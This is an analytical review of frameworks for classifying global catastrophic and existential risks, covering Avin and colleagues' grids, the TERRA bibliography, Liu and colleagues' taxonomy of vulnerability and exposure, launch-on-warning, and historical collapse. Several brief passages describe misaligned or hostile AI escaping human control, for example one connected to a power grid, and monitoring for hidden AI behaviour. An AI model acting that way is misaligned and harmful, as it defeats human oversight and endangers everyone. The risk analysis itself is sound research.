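Avin and colleagues combined critical systems and spread mechanisms in a grid and placed eight hypothetical scenarios in it: an asteroid impact, a super-eruption, a natural pandemic, an ecosystem collapse, a nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised AI and a geoengineering "termination shock". A termination shock would occur if people cooled the planet artificially and then suddenly stopped, letting the suppressed warming return quickly. The researchers chose familiar, plausible scenarios that covered both natural and human-made threats, and did not intend the list to be complete.

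Each cell of the grid pairs one critical system with one spread mechanism and contains the letter of every scenario likely to undermine that system through that mechanism. The natural pandemic, for example, appears in the cell for anatomical systems and biological replicators. Ecosystem collapse affects systems at several levels, from the biogeochemical to the sociotechnological. The colour of a cell shows how many of the eight scenarios share that weakness, from grey for none through two shades of pink to red for three or more.

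The colours are easy to overinterpret because they depend on how the classification divides the scenarios. Natural and engineered pandemics have separate letters, so a weakness common to both counts twice. Nuclear war has one letter, which covers wars between superpowers and wars between smaller states. Splitting it into two letters would darken some cells, although the risk would be the same.

Weaponised AI is the only AI scenario in the grid, although the paper's introduction also mentions accidents in advanced AI. The grid omits misaligned AI, which Ord later judged more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than any other hazard.

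A second grid has the same layout but contains six strategies for reducing risk. Two of them, asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament, each act on a single hazard. Limiting human contact during a pandemic interrupts spread, and restrictions on risky technologies keep dangerous capabilities from reaching more people. Digital resilience and food production without photosynthesis protect critical systems. Shades of green show how many strategies apply to each cell.

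Comparing the two grids is a quick way to look for gaps, since a cell that is red in one and grey in the other marks a common weakness that none of the six strategies addresses. A green cell shows only that a strategy is relevant, not how well it works, so asteroid deflection would get its letter whether it succeeded 90% of the time or 1%.

### Food without sunlight

The main result is that food production without sunlight would help against asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars, since any of them could ruin harvests for years. A government that planned for each separately might pay for asteroid deflection, volcano monitoring and arms control without planning how to feed people if harvests failed.

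David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, whose work Avin and colleagues cite, proposed several foods that need no sunlight, including mushrooms grown on dead wood and bacteria fed on natural gas. People can prepare these food sources without knowing which of the three disasters will come.

The three disasters differ, though, in what else they might destroy. A nuclear war could also destroy the factories, ports and governments needed to produce and distribute the new food, while an eruption on a remote island might leave nearly all of them intact. A food programme designed for the eruption might therefore fail after the war, even if the sky were equally dark.

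Avin and colleagues note that a strategy that helps against several risks is not necessarily the best use of money, and that a decision must also consider probability, effectiveness and cost. Their grids include none of these. To compare strategies, someone would have to multiply the probability of each catastrophe by the share of it that the strategy would prevent, add up the results, and compare the total with the cost.

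On Ord's later estimates, nuclear war accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the combined existential risk from the three disasters, and asteroids account for about a thousandth. That new foods would also help after an asteroid impact therefore adds almost nothing to the case for them. Also on his estimates, cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by a thirtieth would do as much good as removing all three risks.

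This comparison is somewhat unfair to the food strategy, because Ord counted only catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term future. His figures exclude a famine that kills a billion people before farming recovers, but such a famine would be a global catastrophe, which is what Avin and colleagues set out to classify. Food produced without sunlight might save most of those billion lives. Avin and colleagues' case for it is therefore stronger for someone who cares about large, recoverable disasters than for someone who cares mainly about extinction.

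The probabilities are also disputed. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for eruptions with Cassidy and Mani's 2022 estimate, which put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as one in six. The two estimates measure different things, since an eruption can threaten civilisation without ending it. But if even a small share of such eruptions led to mass starvation, volcanoes would be a much larger part of the case for new foods.

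Another obstacle is that, according to Sundaram and Mani, governments and international bodies mostly manage catastrophic risks one hazard, or one class of hazard, at a time. Citing a 2020 study by Kemp and Rhodes, they add that the governance of shared vulnerabilities is much less clearly organised. Arms-control negotiators and astronomers who track asteroids have no particular reason to fund mushroom research. The classification can show that their problems overlap, but someone would still have to be given the responsibility and funding to address the overlap.

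The grids drew attention to other shared problems, including how to control the spread of dangerous technologies, how to protect digital systems from error and malice, and how people would manage if a pandemic restricted human contact. The paper appeared about two years before governments had to answer that last question during Covid-19, and according to a note in the 2024 reprint, Avin and colleagues had not updated the text since. The question was a good one, but a list of hazards that included pandemics might also have prompted it.

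### Finding experts and unfamiliar dangers

Avin and colleagues intended the classification for three uses, including setting priorities and finding relevant experts. They based its categories partly on academic disciplines so that a government facing an unfamiliar risk could quickly see whom to consult. For the laboratory release, the entries point to doctors and transport modellers, and those on failed prevention add people who study workplace incentives and the enforcement of safety rules. Without the entries on failed prevention, a government might think a team of natural scientists was enough.

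The index would be less tidy in practice because, as the paper acknowledges, disciplines and critical systems do not match one to one. Studying a single system often takes several kinds of expert. A government that needed experts quickly would also need their contact details, which someone would have to keep up to date.

The last use was to look for dangers that nobody had studied. Researchers could start from a familiar scenario, change one entry and ask whether the new combination was possible. This might turn up dangers like the virus that attacks several species of fish and travels on ocean currents, which someone working from a list of well-known hazards would probably not think of.

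The large number of possible combinations is a problem. Choosing one each from seven groups of systems, three of spread mechanisms and four levels of failure gives 84 combinations. Since a scenario can involve several of each, the total rises to 13,335, even before the groups are divided into individual systems and mechanisms. The classification doesn't separate plausible combinations from absurd ones, so experts would have to use their judgement. Avin and colleagues also warn that even an exhaustive search would not guarantee against "black swans", events that take everyone by surprise. The search would miss any danger that fits none of the categories.

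The researchers never made a grid for failed prevention. Adding it to the other two parts would split each scenario into many narrower ones, as it does with the two pandemics, and the table would soon become unmanageable. They expected a later version to reveal measures that help across many risks, such as better ways of communicating about risk. Until then, the part of the classification that bears most directly on what institutions should change is also the least developed. The paper states that this part was not meant to be complete or to have mutually exclusive categories.

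Later researchers have taken a similar approach, though not always with the same categories. Sundaram and Mani give the example of Blong, who in 2021 traced the physical, economic and cultural effects of each of four hazards: sea-level rise, a large volcanic eruption, a pandemic and a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the Sun).

### The proposed repository

Avin and colleagues knew that a published table would go out of date, so they proposed a central repository. Experts on each critical system, spread mechanism and type of prevention would write short summaries with pointers to the evidence. Editors from several fields would coordinate the work, make the language consistent and make sure contributors got credit. Their models included the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, an online reference work that specialists write and revise.

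Nobody appears to have built it. The nearest thing is The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), an online bibliography run by CSER. CSER was already asking for volunteers in *Contribute to an existential risk bibliography* (2017), several months before the paper came out, so TERRA did not grow out of the published classification. But four of the classification's six authors, including Avin, helped write the main account of TERRA, *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2020.

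TERRA collects academic publications by searching a large database for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers read the titles and abstracts and mark each publication as relevant or irrelevant. A neural network trained on their decisions then predicts which new publications are worth checking. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, of which 2,313 were marked relevant by at least one person.

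The network saved time but reduced accuracy. In a test, its most inclusive setting found about 96% of the relevant publications, but only about 24% of its suggestions were relevant. On its strictest setting, half of its suggestions were relevant, and it missed half of the relevant publications. Shackelford and colleagues therefore recommended using TERRA alongside manually compiled bibliographies.

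A bibliography of this kind helps researchers find papers, but it does not summarise their findings, which the repository was meant to do. TERRA also sorts its papers mainly by type of hazard or disaster, with tags such as AI, biotechnology, climate change, cosmic disaster, and war or terrorism. Its tags for ecosystem failure and system failure come closest to classifying papers by critical system. Shackelford and colleagues say that other classifications could serve other purposes, and cite Avin's as an example. CSER researchers mostly used familiar labels when they needed ones that volunteers could apply quickly to thousands of abstracts.

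One reason may be that people find it easier to recognise a global catastrophe when it involves a well-known hazard, as the volunteers' decisions suggest. Among papers that at least two volunteers had assessed and at least one had judged relevant, average agreement was 56%. Agreement was significantly higher for papers on AI, biological disasters, biotechnology, climate change and cosmic disasters, reaching 74% for biotechnology. For papers on system failure and ecosystem failure, it was no different from the average. Shackelford and colleagues warned against neglecting risks because they are less distinctive, but noted that the volunteers were not a random sample and that the more distinctive risks might actually be bigger.

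CSER's bibliography, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, is still active. It has monthly updates going back to June 2019 and a map of concepts based on the papers it held in March 2020.

Shackelford and colleagues also imagined a "Doomsday Database" of all the available evidence on the probability and impact of each class of risk. Governments could use it to manage risks together when they threaten similar critical systems or spread in similar ways. It would also supply the probabilities that Avin's grids lack. They pointed to Conservation Evidence, a project that collects studies of how well conservation measures work, as a sign that a database covering a whole subject was possible. But they found it "difficult to see" how a bibliography could be turned into such a database.

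## Vulnerability and exposure as separate parts of risk

Avin and colleagues recorded which systems would fail in a catastrophe and who had failed to prevent it. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at the vulnerabilities and sorted them by how much people had to do with creating them. These range from the body's need for air, which nobody chose, to dangers that governments maintain on purpose. They sorted forms of exposure, the contact between a hazard and a vulnerable system, in much the same way.

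### The risk expression

The taxonomy starts from an expression that is common in disaster studies:

> Existential Risk = Hazard * Vulnerability * Exposure

Liu and colleagues add in a note that it shows how several variables relate and is "not a mathematically valid equation".

Even so, multiplying the factors rather than adding them means that there is no risk if any factor is zero, and that each factor matters more when the others are large. For example, reinforcing a school saves more lives in an earthquake zone than outside one.

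Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply the same expression to AI. They call it "notional" and explain that the multiplication sign only means the factors interact. In their example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), building the plant far from any town (less exposure) or giving the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

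Risk can be calculated by multiplying its factors only if they can be measured, as they can for floods. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes how analysts multiply three quantities: the yearly probability of a flood, the chance that the defences fail during it, and the resulting damage. Suppose a river has a 1% chance each year of rising high enough to test a levee, the levee would then fail one time in five, and the resulting flood would do $500 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $1 million a year. Exposure is part of the damage figure, which depends on how much people have built on the flood plain.

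The calculation works because two of its factors are probabilities and the third is a sum of money. There is no comparable scale for the vulnerability of the world's institutions, so nobody can calculate a number from the expression for existential risk. The committee found that an uncertainty of a factor of three to ten or more is not unusual, even in well-developed assessments of natural and industrial hazards.

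The factors also affect one another. The committee noted that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain. If a stronger levee halves the chance of failure but the property behind it doubles in value, the expected loss is still $1 million a year, and a flood that gets through causes twice as much damage.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to assess because governments and terrorists, unlike asteroids, respond to defences. Suppose a guard protects a building on half of all days, an attacker comes on half of all days, and attacks succeed only when the guard is away. Multiplying the averages gives a successful attack on a quarter of days. But an attacker who knows the guard's timetable will succeed on half of all days, and one who always picks the wrong day will never succeed. The committee concluded that simply multiplying the factors was inadequate for terrorism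 because they are seldom independent and a choice about one changes the others. Cox (2008) had already made a similar objection in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* and recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response before choosing a defence.

The product form conflicts with Liu and colleagues' own claim that vulnerability hardly matters for the very largest hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of the universe uninhabitable. If risk were a product, halving vulnerability would halve the risk however large the hazard was. To match their claim, the function would have to level off once a hazard is big enough to kill everybody.

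Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the expression by dividing by people's ability to cope. They suggest that this ability might be zero if people lost control of a powerful AI system, which would make the risk limitless. Division by zero is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, so this is best read as a figure of speech meaning that people would not recover.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Ontological vulnerability comes simply from being human at this place and time. The other three kinds have counterparts in law. Passive vulnerability corresponds to omission (failing to act), active vulnerability to negligence (acting without enough care to prevent foreseeable harm), and intentional vulnerability to intention.

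Liu and colleagues divide passive and active vulnerabilities further. Built vulnerabilities lie in technology and infrastructure. Institutional ones come from poor direction and coordination by those in charge, and cultural ones come from what ordinary people do and believe.

| Kind | Legal counterpart | Subdivision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | – | – | People need a nearly continuous supply of air, water and food |
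| Passive | Omission | Built | No warning system for super-eruptions |
| Passive | Omission | Institutional | Too little public money for food production without sunlight |
| Passive | Omission | Cultural | Public ridicule of disaster scenarios |
| Active | Negligence | Built | Security flaws in computer chips that the whole world uses |
| Active | Negligence | Institutional | Perverse incentives that block cooperation on known risks |
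| Active | Negligence | Cultural | Distrust of the authorities, which hampers disaster response |
| Intentional | Intention | – | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack |

People can currently do little about most ontological vulnerabilities. For example, human biochemistry works only under a narrow range of physical laws, which regulation cannot change. Liu and colleagues use the category mainly to set such problems aside so that researchers can concentrate on the rest. They include ageing only tentatively, because medicine might one day slow it a great deal, so the category's boundary may change.

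Active vulnerabilities often come from decisions that made sense separately. It makes sense for a farmer to plant the most productive variety of wheat, but if farmers everywhere plant it, one engineered disease could ruin harvests across the world. Liu and colleagues see the same pattern in centralised electricity grids, which a solar storm could disable. They blame competition and globalisation, which spread the most efficient solution everywhere and remove the alternatives that people would need if it failed.

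The taxonomy sorts vulnerabilities by responsibility but does not trace how they develop. Wisner and colleagues' "pressure and release" model does, and Cooke summarised it in 2024 in an introduction to disaster research on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the model, root causes, such as an economic system or the distribution of land, create more specific pressures, which in turn produce unsafe conditions. For the slum dweller in Rio de Janeiro, unequal land ownership might be a root cause, rapid growth of the city a pressure, and a flimsy house on a steep slope the unsafe condition. Strengthening that house would leave the root cause and the pressure in place, so new arrivals would still build houses like it.

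Liu and colleagues make two claims about where law can help that are hard to reconcile. They first write that vulnerabilities become more open to law and policy as one moves from the ontological kind towards the intentional. They later suggest that setting aside both of these kinds lets people focus on the most tractable problems. Both claims may be partly true of intentional vulnerabilities, because a government could end such a vulnerability with a single decision but is unlikely to do so while it values the purpose the vulnerability serves.

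### Launch-on-warning

Launch-on-warning is a policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. In the United States, Liu and colleagues write, a centralised launch authority relies on fallible warning systems, so a false alarm could lead to an accidental nuclear war. They suggest that this danger exists by design, because the government gives up some safety for readiness and deterrence.

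The policy was first meant to fix a different weakness. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, the United States worried in the 1970s that a surprise Soviet attack on its Minuteman missiles and command posts would leave it unable to retaliate. In 1979 it adopted a "launch-under-attack" posture, which required the missiles to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. This made the missiles less vulnerable to a surprise attack while making everyone more vulnerable to a mistaken warning.

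Liu and colleagues support their claim about design by quoting the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who argued that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody. They also cite a 1995 paper for US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, on the benefits of appearing partly "out of control". Neither source shows that anyone wants accidents. Boulding's argument requires some chance that the weapons will go off, but deliberate use alone could provide that chance. A government can also look reckless to its enemies while privately taking great care.

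There is some evidence of such care in Hayes (2026), *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, which summarises a US military instruction on missile warning that includes procedures for avoiding errors and managing any that occur. These procedures would make little sense if the policy were meant to create a chance of error. The government seems instead to knowingly accept the chance of an accident in order to stay ready. Lawyers often call this recklessness and distinguish it from intention, so the legal counterpart is not exact.

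More countries may be adopting the policy. Gebara (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that China was shifting towards launch-on-warning or a similar posture. China had passed 600 deliverable warheads and was on pace to have more than 1,000 in operation by 2030. If several countries keep their forces on this footing, a false alarm in one could cause a real launch, which another country's sensors would then correctly detect.

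An article in War on the Rocks proposes a "decide-under-attack" posture, which would replace a rushed decision with a deliberate one based on evidence of an attack. This would reduce vulnerability to false alarms without removing any warheads, the kind of option Liu and colleagues want people to notice.

### Exposure of society and of nature

Disaster researchers usually define exposure narrowly. PreventionWeb (2015) defines it as the location of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. Liu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any interface between a hazard and a vulnerability. Their examples include decisions, technologies and political habits as well as places.

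Liu and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of exposure. Ontological exposure comes from living on Earth, where super-eruptions happen and asteroids sometimes hit. Intentional exposure comes from arrangements that people make in order to create exposure, such as keeping nuclear and biological weapons as a deterrent. Between these are indirect and direct exposure, which come from arrangements that people make for other reasons. Liu and colleagues split both according to whether society or the natural environment is directly at risk.

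| | Exposure of society | Exposure of nature |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | AI, nuclear power and synthetic biology | Extreme climate change, overfishing |
| Direct | War, or sending messages to possible aliens | Urbanisation, farming and deforestation |

Nature has its own column because people depend on it. Overfishing may not harm most people immediately, but it can leave a later generation with less food and less protection against a bad harvest.

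Liu and colleagues illustrate intentional exposure with New Orleans, which lies between the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Pontchartrain, on the banks of the Mississippi. After Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005, some people argued that abandoning it for good was the most reasonable course. Instead, the government gave residents incentives to return and spent billions of dollars on rebuilding, although it knew the city would remain unsafe even with better defences.

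Liu and colleagues do not condemn this choice. People also stay in Tehran, Kathmandu and San Francisco, despite the known danger of earthquakes, for reasons of culture, history, identity or money. Liu and colleagues think that societies, at every level of government, often decide on grounds other than survival. If so, showing a government that it is in danger will not always make it act.

New Orleans also shows why it is useful to separate exposure from vulnerability. The storm surge was the hazard, and hundreds of thousands of people were exposed because they lived in its path. The vulnerability lay in the defences, which failed in two ways described by the National Research Council committee. Water rose above the levees in some areas, while in others the levees collapsed at water levels they were supposed to withstand because the soil beneath them was weaker than engineers had expected.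 Stronger foundations would have helped only with the second problem, while moving people to higher ground would have helped with both.

The New Orleans example is less useful for humanity as a whole. Residents could move to another city, though some could afford it much more easily than others, and the rest of the country could pay for repairs. Humanity has nowhere else to move and nobody outside to help it rebuild. "Choice" is also an imprecise word for exposure to nuclear weapons, because a few governments keep them and everyone else has to live with the danger.

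### Cases that fit several categories

Liu and colleagues place AI under all three parts of the expression. They put misaligned AI among the intentional vulnerabilities, and elsewhere they list AI as an indirect exposure of society and as one of the technologies that pose existential hazards.

Some scenarios involve a hazard, a vulnerability and an exposure. In Liu and colleagues' physics example, the hazard would be the destructive event, the vulnerability would be life's dependence on the present laws of physics, and the exposure would be the decision to run the experiment. They explain in a note that they count such research as an exposure because of this decision.

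The same reading does not justify the classification's treatment of AI. Misalignment is unintended by definition, so classing it as intentional is odd. Releasing a powerful system without proper testing is closer to negligence, which would make the vulnerability active. The intentional category would fit a person who built an AI system to destroy humanity. A hostile system is also not in itself a weakness of the society it attacks.

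A clearer division would treat the AI system with the wrong goals as the hazard. Connecting it to a power company's controls would create exposure, and a grid that engineers could no longer run by hand would be a vulnerability. Each has a different remedy, and only the hazard is mainly a problem for AI researchers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika instead divide the subject by type of research. Work on alignment makes the AI system less hazardous. Robustness, the ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability, and monitoring reduces exposure by detecting hidden or unexpected behaviour. Work on what they call systemic safety, which addresses problems such as malicious use and poor decision-making, can reduce hazard, vulnerability and exposure. This division is tidier, but it uses "vulnerability" partly for a weakness of the AI system, whereas Liu and colleagues use it for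 a weakness of human society. Monitoring also reduces exposure only if somebody acts on what it detects.

Infrastructure is also hard to classify as either vulnerability or exposure. Liu and colleagues class centralised electricity grids and insecure computer chips as vulnerabilities. Later they suggest that the internet and energy markets might count as exposures, because they create new points of contact between hazards and vulnerabilities. The same cable can be an exposure, because it lets a computer worm into a hospital, and a vulnerability, because the hospital cannot work without it. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoided the question by counting such networks as vulnerability.

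Liu and colleagues call the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability "admittedly thin". They count a failure to coordinate against a known risk, such as climate change, as active, and an unwillingness to find out about unknown risks as passive. On this account the difference depends on what people know, so a passive vulnerability would become active as soon as scientists published a convincing warning, even if nothing else changed. But Liu and colleagues also class the lack of an asteroid defence as passive, although they regard both the danger and the necessary technology as known.

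The corresponding terms for exposure, "indirect" and "direct", raise a different problem because they refer to the length of a causal chain, not fault. It is hard to see why overfishing should be indirect and deforestation direct, since in both cases people make a living by taking too much from nature.

These problems would be serious if the categories were used to count vulnerabilities or assign legal blame, but they matter less if the categories are used as a checklist. Someone who looks for missing defences, careless designs and deliberate risks will probably find more vulnerabilities than someone who only lists hazards, even if some fit two categories.

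### Whether exposure is a useful category

A stronger objection is that exposure adds nothing to the study of global catastrophe. If a hazard reaches everybody, everybody is exposed by definition, so exposure never varies. Cooke gives two replies.

First, the premise is sometimes false. People on a remote island might avoid a pandemic, so governments could prepare such places as refuges. This shows that people can reduce contact with some hazards, but not that contact needs its own category. Liu and colleagues list the lack of refuges as a passive vulnerability.

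Cooke's second reply is that even when everyone is exposed to a threat, that exposure developed over time. If a hostile AI system with at least human-level abilities threatened everyone, it would be natural to ask how humanity went from completely unexposed to completely exposed, and where someone could have intervened. Cooke complains that people in the effective altruism movement, which funds and staffs much research on these risks, had only recently begun to treat the development of such systems as a human process that people could slow or stop.

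This is a good question, but a person could ask it without the word "exposure". Preventing the construction of a dangerous machine also prevents the hazard. The second reply is also weak for asteroids and volcanoes, because humanity has always been exposed to them.

The case for treating exposure separately is strongest where contact with the hazard varies between places or over time, as in a pandemic or with a technology that only some countries have adopted. For dust that covers the whole planet, little seems lost by using only hazard and vulnerability, as Arnscheidt and colleagues do. Cooke would probably not object to this flexibility. The framework in Cooke's post adds two parts to hazard, exposure and vulnerability: people's capacity to manage disasters and their response to the event. Cooke accepts that the five parts overlap and should not be assigned numbers.

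The three-part division has spread beyond Liu and colleagues' paper. According to *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report for the UN disaster-reduction office looked for hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

### Adaptation, law and harmful cures

Liu and colleagues want policy to include adaptation, which makes society more resilient, as well as mitigation, which averts the hazard, for example by deflecting an asteroid or aligning an AI system. Adaptation looks more sensible once researchers accept that smaller shocks might bring down a weak society. It looks pointless if they consider only hazards large enough to kill everyone, however resilient society is. Adaptation can begin before a disaster, alongside mitigation.

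Technical experts may be able to deal with an asteroid largely by themselves, but they cannot remove perverse incentives or public distrust. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that lawyers and political scientists should work on existential risk as equals of engineers and philosophers. They accept that some technical solutions may be indispensable.

Liu and colleagues also expect adaptation to bring benefits even if no catastrophe occurs, because a government that coordinates well and has its citizens' trust will handle ordinary floods and epidemics better. This makes adaptation easier to justify to people who doubt the more extreme scenarios, but it also makes work on existential risk harder to distinguish from good government in general. The paper offers few specific laws that a legislature could consider. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adding so many factors makes a response harder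 to design, and they leave open whether the gain is worth it.

Liu and colleagues also worry about iatrogenesis, a medical term for harm caused by the healer. An attempt to reduce one vulnerability may create another. For example, geoengineering could reduce the damage from climate change but would make the world vulnerable to a termination shock. They also describe how AI-enhanced surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic. But a totalitarian government could use the same tools to find its opponents, and better sensors might reveal hidden nuclear forces, which would weaken deterrence between rival states.

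Institutions, like machines, can cause this kind of harm. Liu and colleagues warn that relying on law and governance brings in the familiar faults of both, and that some proposals for reducing existential risk already overestimate how rational and capable institutions are. A new international body to monitor dangerous technologies might be slow, or it might suffer regulatory capture, as Japan's nuclear regulators did before Fukushima. Governments might then relax their own checks because they believed the new body was keeping watch.

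## Boring apocalypses

Liu and colleagues argue that an existential catastrophe does not require an existential hazard, meaning one big enough to cause it alone. They support this claim by separating vulnerability and exposure from hazard. In a weak enough society, ordinary failures might add up to the same result, which they call a "boring apocalypse".

Suppose harvests fail more often for thirty years, several large governments default on their debts, and countries that no longer trust each other stop exporting food. None of these events would appear on a list of existential hazards, but if together they made the world's supply of food and power collapse, and the survivors never restored it, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

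The argument has five steps:

1. Past societies often collapsed because several stresses interacted.
2. Societies that used to be separate are now joined, so a collapse could be global.
3. A global collapse could become permanent or end in extinction.
4. Indirect paths of this kind may be likelier than a single blow.
5. Removing hazards alone may therefore barely lower the total risk, while making people feel safer than they are.

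The evidence gets thinner from one step to the next.

### What the argument claims

Few people would dispute that vulnerability makes a large hazard worse. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, for instance, depends on how well the survivors would cope. Liu and colleagues say that researchers have mostly treated vulnerability this way, as an aggravating factor. It matters in borderline cases, when a hazard is almost big enough to cause human extinction and society's weakness decides the outcome.

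Their own claim is bolder. They rewrite the risk expression so that the word "existential" no longer applies to the hazard:

> Existential Risk = Hazard * Existential Vulnerability * Exposure

A second version puts the word before "Exposure" instead. Both versions keep the hazard because even a very fragile society needs something to trigger its collapse, but the trigger could be too small for anyone to notice, or it could be many minor events. Cooke goes slightly further, saying that a complex system can change suddenly without any external trigger. The difference is partly a matter of definition, since a bank failure is external to the food system but internal to the world economy.

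The argument for boring apocalypses only requires that some combinations of ordinary problems could be fatal, not that every social problem is an existential risk. Liu and colleagues invite the broader reading when they hope to raise "otherwise mundane considerations" in politics and economics to the level of existential risk, with examples that include unemployment caused by automation and growing inequality. If the category includes everything that weakens society, it contains most of politics and is no help in deciding what to work on.

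Cooke reports that many researchers now ask how much a given problem could add to the overall risk, which is more useful than asking whether it is an extinction risk. Unemployment might add almost nothing, while the world's reliance on a few crops might add a lot. Anyone who claims that a problem adds to the risk has to explain which systems would fail and why people could not repair them.

Liu and colleagues make an exception for the few hazards that would destroy even the strongest society. They mention a disastrous physics experiment and the end of a computer simulation in which humanity might unknowingly be living. The same reasoning applies to vacuum decay, which would change the laws of physics.

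This exception is small if it covers only such cases. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, cites published estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million for the chance that one particle collider would cause a catastrophe. Cosmic rays also constantly collide at much higher energies without destroying anything. The exception would be far larger if it included a hostile superintelligence, which Liu and colleagues accept could be enough by itself.

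### How past societies collapsed

Liu and colleagues took historical evidence from popular books on the fall of civilisations, whose writers disagree about how quickly collapse happens. Jared Diamond wrote that collapse could be slow, with causes that interact in complex ways. The historian Niall Ferguson thought it could be sudden. He compared a civilisation to a termite mound, which can look stable for a long time until a slight disturbance brings on a crisis. Ronald Wright described a "House of Cards effect", in which a society that takes everything its land can provide becomes highly vulnerable to natural fluctuations.

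In each of these accounts, the trigger seems too small for its result, so "boring" describes the causes of a collapse better than its speed.

The more recent *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), which draws on a new database of more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years, supports this. Kemp, a researcher at CSER, defines societal collapse as government, the economy and other systems of power breaking down together, fairly quickly and for a long time. He found that the speed of collapse varied greatly. In Han China, a small uprising grew and captured the capital within five years. The Western Roman Empire took several generations to fall, and people's experience of it depended heavily on where they lived. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have seen towns, coins and soldiers disappear by the time she was sixty, while an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change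 except in who collected his taxes.

The table below combines Kemp's account with *The people’s history of collapse*, a review of his book on the Effective Altruism Forum. The review covers causes in more detail.

| Collapse | Pressures | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt's Old Kingdom, about 2200 BCE | A very long drought in a highly unequal society | Provincial governors took power from the pharaoh, and ordinary people's tombs became richer |
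| Late Bronze Age empires, about 1200 BCE | Raids from the sea, a change in climate, food shortages and the loss of trade in goods such as tin | The whole network came apart in under a century, but most people's health later improved |
| Western Roman Empire, fifth century CE | An end to profitable conquest, corruption, overworked land, divisions among the elite and attacks from outside | Rival kingdoms replaced the empire in the west, and many people who had relied on its markets suffered |

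The Roman and Late Bronze Age cases fit the idea of interacting stresses well. The Egyptian case fits less well, because *The people’s history of collapse* attributes the fall of the Old Kingdom mainly to one severe drought, which looks more like a large hazard striking a vulnerable society.

Kemp's explanation is also more unified than that of Liu and colleagues. He uses "Goliath" for a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour, and argues that such societies contain the causes of their own downfall. Publishers Weekly summarised his view as saying that out-of-control oligarchy has caused societies to break down throughout history. The two explanations are compatible if inequality is the vulnerability and droughts or raids are the hazards. But they lead to different priorities, since a government could diversify its food supply without making society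 more equal.

The evidence has a selection problem. Anyone who studies a collapsed society will find several things wrong with it, but societies that survived also had droughts, corrupt officials and wars. To show that interacting stresses cause collapse, researchers need to compare societies that had similar troubles but different fates. According to Kemp, every state in history has eventually ended, after 326 years on average, but most did not end in societal collapse.

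Kemp also criticises the choice of cases in Diamond's *Collapse*. Four of its five historical examples were small, isolated communities, which makes them a poor guide to a global economy. He considers the Late Bronze Age a closer parallel because its empires and cities depended on one another through trade and politics.

It is also hard to know how bad these collapses were. An inscription from the tomb of Ankhtifi, an Egyptian governor, describes hunger so severe that people ate their own children. Kemp says that a drought does seem to have occurred, but that archaeologists have found little evidence of mass death or cannibalism. The surviving records come mostly from elites, who had the most to lose. People who moved out of a city to farm left fewer remains, so the inhabitants of an emptied city may have died or merely moved away.

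In Kemp's view, many people were better off after a collapse. He gives the modern example of Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991. Ten years later, infant mortality was down by 24% and deaths of mothers in childbirth by 30%, and most measures of welfare had improved even relative to neighbouring countries. This makes it difficult to use history to predict an apocalypse, because history shows that a combination of stresses can destroy a government, which is much easier than destroying a population.

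### Collapse in a connected world

The fall of Rome had no effect on the peoples of the Americas. Liu and colleagues argue that humanity's "civilisational experiments" have since merged into one, so the kinds of failure that used to bring down a single society could now bring down all of them.

Suppose the world has ten societies, each with a 10% chance of collapsing in a given century. The chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion if they are completely separate, but one in ten if they are so closely connected that they either all collapse or all survive. The average number of collapses is the same in both cases, but at least one society is almost certain to survive only if they are separate.

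The real world lies between these extremes. Trade also changes each society's chance of collapse, sometimes lowering it, since a country whose harvest fails can buy grain from one with a good harvest. The Late Bronze Age empires benefited from trade in this way until it stopped.

People in modern societies have also lost the option of returning to hunting and gathering. People in early farming settlements could leave and live this way when the settlement became too oppressive or its crops failed, and *The people's history of collapse* describes this as a common end for such settlements. By the time Rome fell, whole regions specialised in producing a few goods for distant markets, and they suffered when those markets disappeared.

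Dependence has since become far greater. According to Kemp, a hunter-gatherer in ice-age Europe used about 4,000 calories of energy a day for all purposes, while the average European now uses about 230,000. Wheat, rice and maize provide about two-thirds of the world's food energy. More than half of all people live in cities, which past collapses hit hardest. Foraging could feed only a tiny fraction of these city dwellers.

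This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to be much deadlier than most earlier ones, although the historical pattern behind it rests on few cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who made the related point in 2003 that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supplies failed.

Penguin, Kemp's publisher, describes a future collapse as likely to be "global, swift and irreversible". The growth of trade and cities makes it plausible that a collapse would be global and swift, but does not explain why survivors could not rebuild.

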